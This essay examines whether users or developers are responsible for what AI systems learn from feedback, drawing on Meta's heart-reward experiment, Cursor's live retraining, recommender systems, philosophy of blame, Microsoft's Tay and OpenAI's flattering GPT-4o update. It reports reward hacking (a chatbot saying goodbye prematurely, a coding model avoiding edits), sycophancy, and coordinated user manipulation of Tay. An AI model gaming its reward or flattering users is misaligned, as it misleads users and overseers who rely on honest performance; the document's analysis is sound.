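# Should individual users bear responsibility for what interactive AI systems learn from them?

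## How AI systems learn from the people who use them

Interactive AI systems are products whose behaviour changes in response to what people do with them. The most familiar are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and recommender systems, which choose videos, songs or posts to show a person based on that person's and other people's behaviour. Their developers (the companies that build, train and run them) collect ratings, clicks, viewing times and conversations, and use some of this material to change what the product does next. These changes can affect people who had no part in them. For example, if enough users reward a chatbot for flattery, it may become more flattering to other users. People disagree about whether an individual user bears any responsibility for such changes, and much of the disagreement is about how developers use each person's clicks and other data.

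Developers draw on explicit signals, which are feedback users give on purpose, and implicit signals, which are behaviour that a system treats as feedback whether or not the user meant it that way. YouTube lists both among the inputs to its recommendations. Likes, dislikes, "Not interested" clicks and satisfaction surveys are explicit, while watch and search history are implicit. The mix varies by product. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues point out in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* that TikTok's main feed starts from implicit signals such as how long a person watches a video, whereas older social networks began by asking whom the person wanted to follow.

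### From a thumbs-up to a new chatbot

When a user clicks the thumbs-up beneath a ChatGPT answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The conversation and rating may still contain very little about the user's reasons for the rating. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), which surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and analysed the feedback buttons, concluded that the design encourages quick, individual verdicts on performance and discourages discussion among users or feedback from groups.

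OpenAI has published only an outline of the later stages, but Meta has published a good deal more. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on "Love" reactions, hearts that users of its Meta AI assistant can attach to an answer. The paper calls the heart an "implicit" signal, but a user has to press and hold the answer to give it, so it is as explicit as a thumbs-up, which could be used for training in the same way.

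Filtering comes early in the process, but it made little difference for Meta. The team noticed that users rarely reward a refusal, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so training on raw ratings can make the chatbot less safe. They tried to remove such examples with an automatic classifier, saw only a marginal improvement, and left most of the data unchanged, including hostile ratings. They relied on a separate safety score later in the process to counteract the bias.

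Next, the developer pools the ratings. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, so a random million messages would have contained about a thousand with hearts. The team raised the share of answers with hearts to 100,000 of a million training examples. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. Users who never press the button therefore still supply training data, all of it labeled 0.

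The team used this pool to train a reward model, a program that estimates the probability that a given answer in a given conversation will receive a heart. If the reward model's estimate is p, an answer with a heart adds −log p to its error, and an answer without one adds −log(1 − p). A heart on an answer to which the model had given a 1% chance therefore adds about 4.6, while a heart on an answer with a 50% chance adds about 0.7. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the total error. Each heart slightly influences the weights, but no one can afterwards locate a particular user's heart in them. The trained model can score any answer, including answers that nobody has rated. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts.

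A score of this kind is a reward signal, which developers weigh against others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions behind the company's signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight each signal gets matters as much as the choice of signals. Meta's team gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, both based on the judgements of trained annotators, and then built three versions of the chatbot in which the hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

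During the training run, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, the relevant reward model picked the best, and the training program adjusted the chatbot's weights to make answers like that one more likely. A penalty kept the chatbot from changing too much from its starting point. The team repeated this step about 10,000 times, which took one to two days on 256 processors.

Each version was then tested on real users with at least a million prompts. The middle version received 9.7% more hearts than the version trained without them, and the most heavily weighted version received 28% more. Both had a more cheerful tone but were less helpful by the annotators' standard, by about 4% and 16% respectively. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so farewells were over-represented among the rewarded answers, and the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72%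 to 2.0% and 2.8%. The most heavily weighted version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished talking. Users' hearts had produced this habit, though no user had asked for it. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means that training raises a score without improving what the score was supposed to measure.

In May 2025, OpenAI said it checks models before release with automated tests, hands-on trials by staff, safety evaluations, and a trial with a small number of users, in which it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates. User ratings can therefore be used twice, first to train a model and then to judge whether the training worked. These checks can miss problems. In April 2025, a GPT-4o update trained partly on user ratings passed them, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

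Developers can also train AI systems on users' reactions without a feedback button. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model built from 186,000 labelled examples that its developers extracted from ordinary chat logs. Cursor, a company that makes a programming assistant, goes further and retrains on live use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's work with its Composer model and converts their responses into reward signals. It then retrains the model, tests it for regressions, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In one live comparison, the retrained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Reward hacking also occurred here. The scoring rule did not penalise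 the model for code it didn't write, so training favoured clarifying questions over risky edits until the engineers noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the rule. A programmer who deletes a bad suggestion in Cursor probably thinks of it as tidying up, but the deletion may also help train the next version, which other programmers could be using the same day.

### From a watched video to other people's feeds

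Recommender systems have worked this way for much longer, and at greater speed. People who use Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with 400 million daily users including those of its Lite version, cannot avoid giving feedback unless they close the app. *RECAP* (2026) reports that a view counts in a clip's favor if it lasts more than seven seconds or reaches the end, and against the clip if the user swipes away sooner. If someone watches a clip for forty seconds and swipes on without pressing anything, the view still counts in the clip's favor.

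How much her forty seconds count depends on her viewing habits. Kuaishou's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a method that compares each viewing time with the same viewer's earlier times on videos of similar length. The score is the share of those earlier videos that she watched for no longer than this one. If she watched 45 out of 50 for forty seconds or less, the score is 0.9. The system then ranks the scores in a batch of training examples. It gives the top quarter a reward of +1, gives anything with an explicit "dislike" −1, and discards the rest. The same forty seconds can therefore earn a video the full reward if the viewer usually moves on sooner, but have no effect if she usually watches longer. The engineers chose playing time because it is their most plentiful signal and because it tracks the time people spend in the app, which they treat as their most important measure.

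*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, which offers it to other businesses. For each user and item that appears often enough in the data, the system stores an embedding, a list of numbers that sums up what past behaviour implies about that user or item. It deletes the embeddings of users and items that have been inactive for a set time. A neural network combines the embeddings to predict what a given person will do with a given item. When someone acts on a recommendation, the system logs the action and combines it with the data it already holds about the person and the item to make a training example. Training on that example adjusts the person's embedding, the item's embedding and, very slightly, the network. The new embeddings reach the live service within minutes. The network's weights, which change more slowly, are updated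 there less often.

The viewer's embedding is used only for her own predictions, but the video's embedding and the network are used in predictions for everyone, so what one person watches can affect what another person is shown. YouTube explains that its system compares each person's viewing habits with similar habits among other viewers. In a YouTube example quoted by Social Media Today, people who watch certain tennis videos also enjoy jazz videos, so jazz becomes a reasonable guess for another tennis fan who has never searched for it. The first group influenced that guess just by watching what they liked, without recommending jazz to anyone.

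Some AI systems learn from a very large number of users. YouTube counts more than 80 billion signals a day, and *Inherit4Rec* (2026) reports about 50 billion training examples a day from a single page of one short-video platform.

### What changes, and for whom

People use the phrase "learns from its users" for processes that differ greatly in how far their effects extend. When a user asks a chatbot for shorter answers, the program includes that request, along with the other earlier messages, in the input to each new answer. The answers can then stay short for the rest of the conversation without any change to the underlying model, and the effect ends with the conversation. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, still describes large language models as "largely static" once deployed. Temporary chats in ChatGPT are the clearest example. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*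 states that they create no memories and do not train the company's models as long as they stay temporary, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

Personalisation lasts longer but still affects one user. With memory switched on, ChatGPT can draw on a person's past chats, saved details, instructions, files and connected apps when it answers that person again. The user can correct or delete much of what it has stored. Someone whose chats or instructions encourage ChatGPT to praise her changes the answers she herself receives.

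Retraining a shared model changes its weights for everyone who uses it. It is the only one of these processes through which the system itself passes the effects of one user's behaviour on to strangers. Conversations and memories can affect other people through what the user goes on to do. If a chatbot encourages her in a quarrel with her sister, for example, the ordinary moral standards for quarrels apply.

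In practice, learning about one user and learning for all users are not fully separate. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* notes that chats and remembered information from personal accounts may also train the company's models when a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. In a recommender like ByteDance's, the two are hardly separate at all, since a single view updates the personal part and the shared part together. A viewer who only wants better suggestions for herself also helps shape other people's suggestions.

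### Four kinds of responsibility

Calling a user responsible for what a system has learned can mean any of four things. People are causally responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it, whether or not they are to blame. For example, a child who brings a cold to school is causally responsible when classmates catch it. People are blameworthy if they can justifiably be blamed for something they have already done. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to help bring about or prevent something from now on, and it does not require any past fault. People are legally liable if a court or regulator can order them to pay, penalize them or demand a change.

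Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, which go back to Aristotle. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what might come of it. Ignorance is no excuse if it is itself a fault, as when a driver never learned the road signs. The control condition requires that she could have acted otherwise and that the outcome depended enough on her choice. When a learning system does harm and nobody seems to have had enough knowledge or control, writers on the ethics of AI call this a responsibility gap.

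Suppose a user named Ana shows a chatbot her business plans and clicks thumbs-up whenever it praises them. Months later, the developer releases a new version trained partly on ratings like hers. It tells a stranger that his hopeless plan is brilliant, and he invests his savings in the plan and loses them. If the developer's filters kept Ana's ratings, she shares causal responsibility with many other users and the engineers who decided how much a thumbs-up should count, though her share is tiny. It is harder to blame her, because she thought she was only telling a company that she was pleased. She didn't know that her click might affect a stranger's answers, and she had no say in how the developer used it. If she had read how the training worked and kept rewarding praise because she enjoyed it, she would seem to meet the knowledge condition for blame, and the remaining question would be whether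 she had enough control.

Her forward-looking responsibility does not depend on that verdict. Once Ana understands what the button does, she can rate answers for accuracy with almost no effort, and perhaps she ought to. The same could be true even of a user who has never rated anything. Legal liability may fall on the developer instead. The stranger would seek compensation from the developer, and under strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, the company might have to pay even if its engineers had taken every reasonable care.

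Those who hold users responsible argue that people who knowingly shape a system owe some care to others who rely on it. Proponents of developer responsibility reply that the developer chooses which signals the system learns from, sets their weights and decides what to release, and so has knowledge and control that users lack. Supporters of a collective view argue that very many people together shape what these systems learn, and that users and institutions have a joint duty to improve it.

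## The case that users are responsible

Some writers hold that ordinary people are already raising AI, whether or not they mean to. De Kai, a computer scientist who helped pioneer online translation, thinks they are doing it badly. *Raising AI* (De Kai, 2025) urges readers to accept "individual responsibilities as parental guardians and role models" towards systems that copy and amplify their behaviour. People need to understand, he writes, that "we are the training data and act accordingly." He reasons that programmers once wrote a system's behaviour rule by rule, but current systems learn from examples, so their behaviour depends on what people show them. *Why AI today is more toddler than Terminator* (De Kai, 2025) sums this up as "AIs are our children" and asks readers how their parenting is going.

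Most of De Kai's practical advice is about clicking. Georgetown University's *AI Pioneer De Kai Urges Humans to 'Parent' Artificial Intelligence Responsibly* quotes his book's advice to click more on stories that take contrasting perspectives or explain other cultures, and to "like" or share reasoned, respectful discussion instead of insults and trolling. He also holds engineers responsible, saying in an interview for Strike Graph's *The AI Creator's Confession* (2025) that they have great power and must not forget the responsibility that comes with it. But he told his Georgetown audience that no regulation or company guardrail changes the fact that the public are the role models.

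In *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X and the author of *Scary Smart* (2021), tells people never to click on recommended content or ads, to search for what they need instead, and never to like or share anything they know is fake. He also wants them to stop using AI that spies, discriminates or spreads falsehoods, to say so publicly, and to use and praise AI that helps people, such as translation tools. He has little faith in votes and petitions. He admits that his own restraint makes no difference overall while so few people share it, but adds, "If all of us did this, the machine would change."

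The two programmes do not fit together well, because users who follow Gawdat's advice and ignore what AI systems recommend to them withhold many of the signals that De Kai wants them to send. But both men rely on the same two claims, that users help to cause what AI systems become and that users control what they reward. Philosophers' work on fairness and on character supplies two further arguments, independent of either book.

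### Helping to cause what others receive

The causal argument is that AI systems learn from what users do, and what they learn affects other people. Anyone who knowingly helps to cause effects on others should take reasonable care about them, so users who know how these systems learn should take care over what they teach. The reviewer in Mindplex's *We are the training data* (2025) drew this conclusion for himself. He expects social media systems to amplify for everyone whatever he appears to like, so he resolved to stop impulsively liking posts that could do harm if they spread, even accurate ones.

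For shared models the first two premises are true, as Meta's hearts and Kuaishou's viewing times illustrate. However, De Kai's talk of role models conflates two kinds of learning. A language model learns to imitate text that people have written, so it can pick up their manners. A recommender learns to predict what people will watch or click. Someone who leaves rude comments may help teach it that rude posts hold attention, but she does not make the recommender itself rude. She influences it as a member of the audience, and people in an audience can reward things they would never say themselves.

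The premise about care holds only for effects that a person could foresee, and users often can't foresee even the direction of an effect. The Meta AI users who left hearts on friendly farewells couldn't have known that they were training a chatbot to say goodbye too early. If a Kuaishou viewer watches a cruel clip to the end because she is deciding whether to report it, her viewing counts in the clip's favour by default. De Kai's advice can also misfire. If a reader opens an article from the other political side and abandons it in irritation after three seconds, a system that tracks reading time may show her fewer articles from that side.

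Users can predict some effects more easily than others. Someone who shares a post she knows is fake can expect the system to show it to more people, and someone who rewards an answer she knows is false can expect, if anything, more answers like it. Gawdat's rule against liking or sharing known fakes is therefore the best-supported instruction on either man's list. Even this rule depends on one person's contribution being large enough to matter, which critics deny.

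### Owing a fair share

Users might owe something because they benefit from other people's feedback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* traces the underlying principle, fair play, to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who formulated it in 1955, and to John Rawls, who took it up. When people cooperate under common rules for their mutual benefit, participants owe each other a fair share of the burdens. Someone who takes the benefits without contributing acts wrongly, even if the scheme survives without her help. Applied to chatbots, the argument would be that other people gave up time and some privacy to provide the ratings that improved the answers users enjoy, so anyone who accepts that benefit should contribute in turn.

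Robert Nozick objected that the principle would let people put others in their debt just by giving them benefits. He imagined neighbours who set up a public entertainment system and assign every adult a day to run it. A resident who has sometimes enjoyed the programmes, but never agreed to the scheme, surely does not owe the neighbours a day's broadcasting. This objection applies less to AI products than to governments. TikTok's users accept its benefits by choosing to open it, whereas citizens receive national defence whether or not they accept it.

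A. John Simmons, who drew that distinction between accepting and receiving, raised another doubt that applies better here. He argued that even in democracies, people commonly see public benefits as something they have bought from a central authority with their taxes, not as the result of their fellow citizens' cooperation. A ChatGPT subscriber fits this description fairly well, since she has paid a company for a product. *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, which defends a duty to support medical research, reports a similar objection from Brassington that people who never volunteer for studies are not free riders, because they pay for their medicine through taxes or insurance.

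George Klosko, the leading defender of fair play, thinks people can owe a share of a scheme's burdens without having accepted its benefits, but only if the goods are worth the effort, people need them for a satisfactory life, and the scheme distributes benefits and burdens fairly. A video feed does not meet the second condition. It is hard to argue that commercial AI in general meets the third, because users supply the ratings unpaid and the developer's owners keep the profits.

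Medical ethics has the most developed parallel. Mittelstadt, Benzler and colleagues (2018), in *Is there a duty to participate in digital epidemiology?*, asked whether people must let researchers use their social media data to track disease. They distinguished a duty to share existing data from a duty to create new data. They judged the duty to share to be strong when a threat is imminent and the research could plausibly help, and weak when the benefits are both implausible and distant. Improving a company's chatbot is far less urgent than containing an epidemic, and giving a thumbs-up creates new data. They also cite an argument by Schaefer and colleagues that a complaint about free riding makes sense only if joining in would reduce the burden on people who already contribute, which one more person rating ChatGPT's answers would not do.

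Philosophers disagree about whether people have a duty to share even medical data, where the public benefit is much clearer. *Rethinking the ethical principles of genomic medicine services* argues that everyone has a duty to share genomic information, and that the duty is stronger for patients who stand to benefit directly. Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development?*, rejects such a duty for health records. One of his reasons, according to *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, is that the obligation to rescue someone in immediate danger does not apply to data sharing, because sharing data involves no direct relation between two people.

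A duty to rate answers would also burden users more than it seems to. A thumbs-up can release the whole conversation for training, so a woman who has been asking ChatGPT about her own illness would give up privacy by rating an answer. And a person who does owe other users something might be free to contribute in a different way. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, discusses the recent objection that people who benefit from a scheme should be able to choose how they reciprocate. A ChatGPT user might prefer to report a security flaw or pay for her subscription.

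Fair play therefore supports a duty to supply feedback only very weakly. It better supports a duty of restraint, because a person who benefits from other people's honest ratings has a reason not to add ratings she knows are misleading.

### Controlling what one rewards

"We control the training data," De Kai said at Georgetown, just after remarking that people who work in machine learning control very little else. Here "we" includes both engineers and the public. Engineers control the data by deciding what to collect, what to discard and how much weight to give the rest, while the public controls it only by supplying it.

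One argument for holding users responsible is that people are responsible for what they control. No engineer or regulator can decide for a user which answers to praise or which videos to finish. On this view, those choices are the user's responsibility, however well or badly everyone else behaves.

The conclusion applies to the act of rewarding, but not to whatever a system learns from the reward. Meta's experiment shows the difference. When the engineers gave hearts more weight, the chatbot said goodbye more often, without users having to change their behaviour.

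De Kai's account of AI also suggests that users' control is fragile. He believes that badly raised systems manipulate people unconsciously through fear. In the Strike Graph interview, he said that people are too busy to examine their assumptions on every issue, and in his preface, he adds that conscious empathy takes more mental effort than people struggling to feed their families can typically spare. If he is right, the people these systems influence most may be the least able to reward them wisely. He could answer that weak self-control is a reason to practise, as it is for someone with a bad temper. Gawdat's refusal to swipe mindlessly suggests that a determined person can manage such self-control. That would support advising people to try harder, but not blaming them much if they fail.

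Hugo Rifkind, who interviewed Gawdat about *Scary Smart*, asked why it should be any easier to change everybody when Gawdat had already given up hope that the few thousand people who deploy AI would change direction. "It's not," Gawdat replied. "But it is the only way." His answer would be powerful if nothing else could work, but developers have changed course without waiting for their users to behave better. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and Cursor's engineers rewrote a scoring rule when they saw that their model was avoiding edits.

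Users can control their deliberate signals, since nobody makes them press the heart beneath an answer they know is wrong. They have much less control over implicit signals, because they would have to monitor their own attention all day, and on some apps the only way to stop sending these signals is to leave.

### Conduct and character

Even if a single click has no effect on what a system learns, a user might still deserve criticism for what the click shows about her. A man who enjoys tormenting a lifelike robot, for example, seems cruel even if the robot feels nothing and nobody else finds out. If how someone treats a machine can express a vice, so can how someone treats a machine that learns, whatever it learns.

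Philosophers have worked out this argument mostly for robots. Cappuccio et al. contend that people who mistreat social robots cultivate vices in themselves. Robert Sparrow agrees that cruelty to a robot can reveal a vice, but he doubts that kindness to one reveals a virtue, because virtue takes practical wisdom, which includes seeing clearly what one is dealing with. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, replies that vice takes practical wisdom too, since a person who sets out to damage a robot has to know where it is vulnerable. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tested whether observers judge people asymmetrically, as Sparrow's view would suggest, and did not confirm that they do. Observers' reactions cannot settle which philosopher is right. The dispute matters for De Kai's programme because he asks for good conduct as well as restraint,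 and on Sparrow's view a person who is polite to a chatbot earns no moral credit for it.

Gawdat makes a more ambitious argument. He told Rifkind that AI systems show signs of consciousness, and he compares putting them to work on selling, gambling, spying and killing to giving those jobs to an innocent child. If he were right, users could wrong the system itself. The argument from character does not depend on such a contested claim, and Mindplex reports that De Kai also sets aside metaphysical questions about consciousness.

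This argument is attractive because it does not require showing harm, but that is also its main limitation here. Tormenting a chatbot would reflect just as badly on a person if the developer deleted every conversation overnight. The argument therefore supports criticizing how the person behaved, but does not make them responsible for what the system learned. Many of the signals a system learns from also reveal nothing about character, since someone who watches something for forty seconds may only be tired.

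If a user knows that what an AI system learns from her may reach strangers, and she still rewards it for a flattering falsehood, she shows some indifference to those strangers. The fault then lies in her attitude to other people, and the machine's nature hardly matters.

### Parents, engineers and neighbours

De Kai uses the comparison with parents partly to motivate readers. The South China Morning Post's *AI scientist De Kai offers a new vision for 'parenting' AI* quotes him as saying that having children, more than anything else, makes adults want to become better versions of themselves. The comparison may well motivate some readers, but whether they have anything like a parent's duties depends on how closely their position resembles a parent's.

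Parents watch the same child for years, see what praise or scolding does, and adjust. A user who rates a chatbot's answer never learns what effect the rating had. Even if a new version behaves differently months later, she can't tell whether her rating helped cause the difference.

Parents also have a great deal of control over a small child's surroundings, while a user normally meets an AI system after its developer has trained and released it. De Kai counts at least a hundred AIs for each of the world's eight billion people, or 800 billion "artificial children." This count treats each person's AIs as hers alone to raise, but two users' video recommendations are not separate children when they come from a shared model. A user might be considered a parent of her own recommendations, but she is only one of a great many people using the shared model.

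Most parents have chosen their role or at least accepted it, whereas a user wanted an answer to a question. This difference is less decisive if duties can come with a role nobody chose, such as being someone's brother, as some philosophers think according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Critics respond that family duties rest on intimacy, personal contact and knowledge of each other's character. A user has none of these with a recommender, so even if some unchosen roles carry duties, she would not have a parent's duties toward it.

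*Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that people should think of AI as something to raise but argues that De Kai misidentifies the parents. It points out that children also copy their classmates and neighbours, which does not make those people parents. In the essay's version of the analogy, the engineers who train a model are its early parents, because they shape its basic values, and the companies that deploy it are its later parents. Regulators resemble child protection services. Users are the community the child moves through, influential "but not responsible in the way a parent is." The essay adds that De Kai suggested readers organise themselves like a parent-teacher association, but that ten months after publication his link for this led to a newsletter subscription page.

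The essay goes slightly too far when it denies users any part in a model's early formation. Cursor keeps retraining its model on live use, so users' reactions to one version help shape the next before anyone uses it. But the essay's main point is right. Engineers decide which reactions count and what to do about the results, which is much closer to what parents do.

De Kai's best reply is that communities have duties as well. His preface ends with the proverb "It takes a village." Neighbours who never agreed to raise a child should still not teach him to steal, and should speak up if they see him in danger. This reply keeps a worthwhile part of his argument but gives up the parental role. Neighbours have lighter duties than parents, largely of restraint, and can assume that someone else is raising the child. They can also usually see the child, which users cannot.

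A reader who commented on *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* mentioned another comparison, the robot ethicist Kate Darling's likening of robots to pets, which divides responsibility more plainly. A guest who feeds a dog at the table may be teaching it to beg and should stop when asked, but people hold the owner responsible if the dog bites someone.

De Kai himself expects users' influence to fade, because later systems will learn mainly from other AIs in laboratories. He told his Georgetown audience that they belong to the last generation of humans who will parent AIs. He offers this as a reason to hurry, but it is equally a reason to look more closely at the people who run the laboratories.

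### Saboteurs, careless users and children

The case for blame is strongest against people who set out to corrupt a system. Suppose a group agrees to reward a chatbot for dangerous medical advice, hoping that patients will receive it. The members know what they are trying to teach, so they are blameworthy even if the developer's filters catch every rating. If the filters fail, the developer may deserve blame too, but that doesn't reduce the group's blame, just as an unlocked door does not excuse a burglar. The users who goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into abusive posts in 2016 are an example of such a group.

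Deliberately misleading a system is not always sabotage. When an irrelevant ad keeps returning, Gawdat lets it run to use up the advertiser's budget and "confuse the AI." Someone who clicks at random to hide her interests from a tracker is doing something similar. Both corrupt the data on purpose, but they do it to resist a system they think works against them. Whether that excuses them depends mainly on whom they expect to hurt. Annoyance is not a good enough excuse if they expect other users to get worse answers.

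Careless users fall between these groups and people who do their best. They know that their ratings may train a shared model, but they rate answers without reading them. How much this matters depends on what they are rating and what they know about it. A careless thumbs-up for a birthday poem is trivial. A pharmacist who notices a wrong dose in an answer, but still rates the answer highly because she likes its tone, has ignored a danger that she was unusually well placed to see.

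People should not be blamed for what they could not have been expected to know. A speaker at a Brookings panel (2026) said that relatively large numbers of young people use chatbots and AI companions that were not designed for children. A ten-year-old who rewards a chatbot for crude jokes cannot be expected to guide its development. Many adults also have a good excuse. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* found that patients are often unaware of how others may use their records over time, and people probably think harder about their medical records than about their video feeds. A driver who never learned the road signs is at fault because everyone knows that drivers must learn them. People who open TikTok face no comparable expectation, and developers publish only part of what a conscientious user would need to learn.

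### A modest duty

A version of the view survives these objections, but it asks much less of users than De Kai or Gawdat do. An adult who knows that her deliberate feedback may train a model used by others should not reward what she knows to be false or dangerous to those users, at least when she gives up almost nothing by holding back. This duty is forward-looking and mostly a matter of restraint. She does not have to rate anything, seek out contrasting opinions for the system's benefit or police her own viewing. Her duty also does not reduce what the developer owes to the people who rely on its product. Ana, who rewarded a chatbot for praising her business plans, could meet this duty by enjoying the praise but not pressing the button whenever she knew the praise was undeserved.

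## The case that developers are responsible

Ana decides whether to press thumbs-up when a chatbot praises her business plan, but the developer decides whether to train on her rating, how much to weight it against other signals, and whether to release the resulting model. According to the argument from control, the developer is responsible because it makes these later decisions. The argument for user responsibility relies on the same principle, that people answer for what they control, but the developer controls much more of the process.

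OpenAI accepts the factual premise, writing of ChatGPT's training that the set of reward signals "and their relative weighting, shapes the behavior we get." Meta's experiment with hearts also supports it. The chatbots differed because engineers gave the hearts different weights, which no user could have changed.

Developers control the settings but not every result. Meta's engineers, for example, did not choose to build a chatbot that says goodbye too often, and only later found that they had. A developer is to blame for a harm only if it could have foreseen the harm, or at least could have found the problem before people outside the company did. Two well-documented failures, the first with hostile users and the second with pleased ones, test how much a developer can foresee.

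### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), about 40 million people in China were already using the company's chatbot XiaoIce, and Microsoft wondered whether something similar would work in "a radically different cultural environment." Tay learned to converse partly by analysing the tweets people sent it and reusing their language. Microsoft advertised it with the line "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets" (Future of Life Institute, *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, 2016).

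Within a day Tay was tweeting that the Holocaust was "made up" and that black people belonged in concentration camps. It began by repeating what users said and later produced inflammatory conversations of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. People who had done little to provoke it also received abuse. When a reporter for MIT Technology Review expressed doubt that Tay could summarise an encyclopedia entry, it replied with a remark about rape. Microsoft took Tay offline in less than 24 hours. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

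A Microsoft spokesperson first told eWeek that Tay's behaviour came from "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse its commenting skills. A day later Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised. He too described a coordinated attack, but he admitted "a critical oversight" and accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time." Lee took responsibility for failing to foresee the attack, not for the tweets themselves. He added that Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering and tested Tay with diverse groups of users, and that it could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes.

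In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that for developers of learning software, "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse." They distinguish learning software from ordinary software, whose code is fixed at release and which someone on the staff usually understands well enough to trace an error to its cause. Learning software keeps changing its own program after release in response to its interactions, and probably nobody understands it that well. Its developer therefore has to expect surprises and guard against them in advance, even without knowing what they will be.

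They also describe what Microsoft could have done. If staff had monitored Tay closely during its first day, they argue, the public would have seen none of the offensive tweets, and the attackers would not have known whether they were succeeding. This was feasible because Tay averaged more than 4,000 tweets an hour, and twenty people spending ten seconds on each tweet could have checked 7,200 an hour. Microsoft could also have run the experiment with volunteers and controlled what they fed the chatbot, as a university ethics board would probably have required. Or it could have let the software learn about conversation without speaking in public. Their example is Candid, a social media platform whose software learned to score people's posts and held back the most negative. A mistake by that software affected one person's post. MIT Technology Review reported a simpler suggestion from the AI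 expert Azeem Azhar, who thought Tay should have refused to respond to words such as "Holocaust" or given a stock reply.

Miller and colleagues set a very high standard when they call it reckless to release learning software without a clear sense of the range of ways it might develop. By that test, many current AI products are reckless, including useful ones. But Microsoft is at fault even by the weaker standard that developers should foresee dangers that are common knowledge. The company invited the public to teach Tay and let it repeat what it learned to anyone. The BBC's *Tay* remarked that the affair confirmed what people already knew, that people on the internet can be cruel.

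The attackers are still to blame. Miller and colleagues agree, since they count the people who train a learning system among those who share responsibility for it.

### The flattering update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more flattering, although the users whose ratings went into it had not attacked the model. OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers.

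OpenAI has not published how it weighted its training signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the older signal and 0.5 on predicted user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has no weight, training favours the honest answer by 0.8 to 0.6. If approval has 40% of the weight, training favours the flattering answer by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the users' ratings are the same. The result changes once approval has more than a third of the weight.

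Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. The company had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone justified holding the update back, and it released the update because the trial users had reacted well.

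The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new model complimented people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

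OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and wrote that it is "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly." The statement is weak evidence by itself, because a company may accept responsibility for the sake of its reputation. A good reason to agree with it is that only the developer can see the pattern across users' ratings and decide what it means. A thumbs-up shows that one person liked one answer. Someone who gives one to a kind answer after a bad day has made no mistake, and she cannot see that millions of similar ratings are making the model more flattering.

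OpenAI had more warning than Microsoft, because it had already identified flattery as a danger. Its worst mistake was probably failing to test for it, not overruling its testers. Staff may have vague doubts about many models that turn out well, so a developer cannot cancel a release every time. But OpenAI could have measured flattery. The live trial was a poor substitute, since it measured whether users liked a model that OpenAI had partly trained to be liked. OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery before releasing models and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block its release.

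### Profit and cheap precautions

Developers also earn money from what their systems learn. A common principle of fairness holds that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear the losses it causes and not leave them to bystanders. Users supply most of the feedback unpaid, so it would be odd to make them pay for the harm the product does.

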